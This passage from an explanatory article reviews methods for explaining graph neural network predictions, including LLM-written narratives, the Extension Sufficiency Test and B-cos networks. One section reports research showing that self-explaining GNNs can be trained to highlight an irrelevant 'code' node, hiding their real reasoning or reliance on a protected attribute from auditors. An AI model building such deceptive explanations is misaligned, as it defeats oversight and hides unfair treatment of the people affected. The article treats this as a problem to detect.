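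The narrative alone scored significantly higher than the graph display on four of the eight ratings. Participants found it more understandable (an average of 4.3, compared with 3.3), more satisfying, more convincing and more suitable for communicating a prediction. Differences in trust, insight, confidence and willingness to use the method were not significant. The narrative and graph display together scored higher than the graph display alone on all eight, and 19 of the 20 participants called the narratives a useful addition. These results are all opinions, and no participant had to predict what a GNN would do or find an error in an explanation.

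The printed narratives contain errors that such a test might have caught. One player's narrative says that small forwards often earn high salaries, which supports the prediction "High Salary". Another's says that the position is less often associated with a high salary, which supports "Low Salary". GNNExplainer's importance scores have no sign, so they don't show which way a feature pushed the prediction. The language model had to supply the direction, and its prompt told it to use outside knowledge and tell an engaging story.

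The second player has two narratives, one for a display of seven nodes and one for a display of fourteen. In the seven-node narrative, he makes and attempts fewer field goals and may score less than his peers, but in the fourteen-node narrative he ranks particularly high in two-point attempts and scores 21.9 points. A reader who saw only one narrative would have no reason to doubt it.

*GnnXemplar* explains whole classes instead of single predictions. It surveyed 60 people, who each saw five explanations as both text and a graph and chose the format they preferred. They picked text in 200 of 300 cases, and 45 people chose it more often than the graph. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a graph that the researchers had deliberately kept small and simple. The survey is good evidence that people dislike crowded graphs, but it did not test how well they understood either format.

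The method has an advantage over free text because its explanations are rules that a program can run. It first uses the GNN's final vectors to pick typical nodes from each class. A language model then writes a short program to recognise the nodes that each typical node represents, revises the program after seeing its errors, and translates it into plain language. On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the GNN on 78 to 93 percent of the test cases.

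Some of that agreement may be circular, because the rules can use the GNN's predicted labels for neighbouring nodes. A rule that labels a paper "neural networks" because the GNN gave most of its neighbours that label could be accurate without showing which words mattered.

Even so, one rule exposed a fault in the GNN. In a network of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users were mostly linked to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described links to other inactive users. The researchers looked at the GNN's predictions and found that the rule matched them, because the GNN was wrongly labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too.

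### Giving the language model the GNN's vectors

*From Nodes to Narratives* (August 2025) presents a method that tries to base the text on what the GNN computed. The paper calls explaining a GNN from its input and prediction alone "theoretically wrong", because another model could make the same predictions for different reasons and would get the same explanation. This objection also applies to GraphNarrator's final model, although that model may have learned some general tendencies of the GNN in training.

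The new method converts each node's GNN vector into a few artificial tokens and inserts them into a language model's prompt. Training the converter brings these tokens closer to the meaning of the node's text and preserves which nodes the GNN treats as similar. The language model also receives the predicted label, decides whether each neighbour supports it, and gives a one-sentence reason. The supporting nodes form the highlighted part of the graph.

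In one published example, the GNN labels a product "Sports & Outdoors", and the prompt represents the neighbouring products by their converted vectors. The language model describes one neighbour as possibly "a yoga mat or a resistance band" and another as "a water bottle or a towel". The reasons for and against the label depend on these guesses.

The table shows how often the GNN kept its label when it received only the highlighted nodes, and how many nodes that took on average.

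| Method | Labels kept, Cora | Nodes, Cora | Labels kept, Amazon products | Nodes, Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classified node alone | 77.5% | 1.0 | 67.8% | 1.0 |
| Language model with GNN vectors | 86.5% | 2.1 | 91.1% | 4.3 |
| Plain language model | 94.5% | 3.3 | 86.0% | 4.9 |
| Random half of the neighbourhood | 93.7% | 18.7 | 91.0% | 7.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 96.5% | 17.9 | 94.5% | 5.7 |

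The evidence that the GNN's vectors make explanations more faithful is mixed. On the Amazon products, the vectors seem to help, since the method kept more labels than a plain language model and used fewer nodes. On Cora, the plain language model kept more labels, but used about one extra node.

A removal test on Cora is more worrying. Removing the nodes that the language model had marked as supporting the label lowered the GNN's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the same number of random nodes. But removing the nodes marked as opposing the label lowered it by 7.8 points. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell by 4.2 points without the supporting nodes and 4.7 without the opposing ones. The drop may have been bigger for the opposing nodes because there were more of them, but a reader would still expect accuracy to rise when evidence against the correct answer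 is removed.

Experts who compared the written explanations with GNNExplainer's output showed no clear preference. The texts had higher average ratings on seven of eight measures for Cora, but on only three for the Amazon products. No difference exceeded half a point on a five-point scale. The paper gives no guarantee that the texts reflect the causes of a prediction.

### A highlight that works as a code

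A self-explaining GNN has two parts, an extractor $e$ that selects some nodes or edges and a classifier $g$ that predicts the label from this selection:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The classifier works only with the selected part, but the extractor has access to the whole graph and can pass on the answer through its choice of what to select, much as the first component did in the invented film review about Iran. The explanation can therefore be unfaithful even though the classifier uses nothing else. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how unfaithful such explanations can be.

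Their simplest example uses graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node with no links. Their presence reveals nothing about the class. The extractor can nevertheless follow this rule:

| Nodes in the graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
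| At least as many red as blue | The green node | Class 0 |
| More blue than red | The violet node | Class 1 |

Every prediction is correct. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then uses green and violet as a code for the result. A display of this explanation would shade one irrelevant node and leave all the evidence unshaded. Another equally accurate model could swap the two colours, so the green node would "explain" the opposite class.

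Azzolin and colleagues proved that this kind of solution can achieve the best possible value of the training objective for five published designs. The proof assumes that the extractor gives all-or-nothing scores and that every graph contains a suitable set of nodes, one for each class. In a collection of texts, the comma and the full stop could serve as the code. Training for short explanations doesn't rule this out, because an explanation can't be shorter than a single node.

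They then deliberately trained GNNs to give such explanations. An extra term in the training objective pushed the scores of chosen nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0. Besides the coloured graphs, they used handwritten digits turned into graphs, molecules, and film reviews in which every sentence contained one comma and one full stop. On the reviews, the mask-learning design GSAT was 82.6 percent accurate when trained to give punctuation as its explanation, compared with 84.0 percent after ordinary training. The nodes it highlighted matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of 97 percent, where 100 is a perfect match.

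The attack succeeded in 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset. In the twelfth, the model was still accurate, but its explanations matched the planted ones less well, with an F1 score of 59 percent. The attacker has to control the training. A company that sells access to a model does, and could hide that the model relies on a protected attribute. In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to highlight what people would expect while also relying on other attributes, so comparing the explanations with human expectations would not reveal the deception.

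### Why deletion tests can miss the code

Suppose a graph has five red and three blue nodes, so the extractor selects the green one. If a program keeps only the green node, leaving zero red and zero blue nodes, the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. Randomly deleting edges doesn't change the result either, because the extractor only counts nodes. If the program deletes the green node, the classifier loses its code and the output changes. The explanation appears both sufficient and necessary, although it omits the red and blue nodes.

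Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which tries many graphs between the explanation alone and the complete graph:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

$R$ is the explanation, and $d$ measures how far the two predictions differ. In the example, one of these graphs keeps the green node, all three blue nodes and only two red ones. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation. EST uses the worst case because one such change is enough to show that something outside the explanation mattered.

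Testing every possible graph would take too long, so the researchers allowed each test 50 altered graphs per explanation. The table shows the share of explanations from the manipulated GSAT models that each test rejected. All of these explanations are known to be unfaithful, so a higher share is better.

| Data | Keep only the explanation | Remove the explanation | Delete random edges outside it | EST |
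|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12% | 15% | 11% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Film reviews | 51% | 19% | 14% | 62% |

EST did best in every row but still missed about half of the bad explanations for the coloured graphs. With more attempts, its rejection rate rose to about 65 percent, while the other tests gained nothing or levelled off at about 17 percent.

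EST can also reject a correct explanation if the GNN behaves oddly on incomplete graphs, as with the nitro group that got the wrong label on its own. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider passing an unfaithful explanation worse. But like $\text{Fid}_-$, the test cannot detect padding, so an explanation that highlights the whole graph always passes.

### Codes that appear by themselves

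Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models normally, with settings that favoured short explanations, and some still produced codes. On the coloured graphs, a design called SMGNN was 98.9 percent accurate, but it highlighted green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 87 percent of its explanations. On the handwritten digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels and was still 86.8 percent accurate. Another design, DIR, highlighted punctuation and common function words in film reviews.

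Other models did much better. GSAT found the digits themselves, with an accuracy of 94.7 percent, and EST rejected only 2.4 percent of its explanations. SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the reviews. GSAT highlighted entire reviews, so EST rejected none of those explanations.

These results don't show how common the problem is in everyday use. For DIR, the researchers limited the explanation to 1 or 10 percent of the graph, instead of the usual 50 or 60 percent, which makes a code more likely. The experiments also tested only models that label whole graphs. Azzolin and colleagues argue that the same problem can occur when a GNN labels single nodes, for instance by whether a node has more red or blue neighbours.

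### Explaining the explanation again

A self-explaining GNN may also select different edges when its own explanation is fed back into it as input. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this inconsistency to message passing. The model scores each edge from the vectors of the nodes at its ends. In the second run, messages from neighbouring nodes are weaker or absent, so these vectors change, and the edge scores can change too.

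On artificial graphs with a known pattern, the scores that changed were mainly those of edges outside the pattern. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a firm high or low score for some edges, while the scores of others depend mostly on their surroundings. To test this, they checked whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did. Under mild pressure towards short explanations, irrelevant edges were more sensitive to their neighbours' scores than important ones were. Under very strong pressure, the important edges became sensitive too, and accuracy fell from about 95–97 percent to 81 percent. Forcing explanations to be very short can therefore make both the predictions and the highlights less reliable.

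They use the inconsistency to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m_1$ in the first run and $m_2$ in the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 in both runs and another falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the first keeps its 0.8 and the second drops to 0.54, so their order reverses. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several designs and datasets, for about 4 to 6 percent more computing time.

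The correction relies on the assumption that repeatable scores are more trustworthy, but the colour code is a counterexample. If a program feeds only the green node back to the extractor, the extractor selects it again, so a useless explanation is perfectly consistent. The violet node fails this test because the rule selects green when no red or blue nodes are left. Checking consistency can remove accidental highlights, but it doesn't show whether a stable highlight is evidence or a code.

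### Contributions that add up exactly

B-cos networks, which came from research on images, take another approach to explanation by design. They have no separate extractor. Instead, they use layers whose calculations a program can summarise exactly for any given input. A B-cos unit with weights $w$ computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\, \hat w \cdot x$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x, w)$ measures how well the input's direction matches the weights. For $B = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. For larger $B$, the output shrinks when the match is poor, which is meant to make the learned weights resemble patterns in the data.

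For one particular input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer amounts to a set of weights. Averaging over neighbours in a GNN is also a weighted sum. If the GNN uses only such steps and no added constants, its output for a graph is

$$y = \sum_j W_j(G) \cdot x_j$$

where $W_j(G)$ combines all the weights that apply to node $j$ in this graph. Each term is one node's contribution. The terms add up exactly to the output without a baseline, and no relevance disappears into constants, as it can with LRP.

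Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't show what would happen without a node. Suppose a single unit with $B = 2$ gives equal weight to mentions of reinforcement learning in P and Q. With both present, the output is 1.41, and each contributes 0.71. If Q's mention disappears, the output falls by 0.91 to 0.50, so a reader who took Q's contribution as the effect of losing it would underestimate the drop. The drop is larger because the remaining input matches the weights less well, which shrinks P's contribution too.

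The approach also requires developers to build the GNN from these layers, so it can't explain an ordinary GNN that is already in use. On a text-attributed graph, the contributions are exact for the node vectors, but they are exact for the words only if the text encoder has the same kind of layers. With a standard encoder, a program would need one of the usual attribution methods to trace a paper's vector back to its words.
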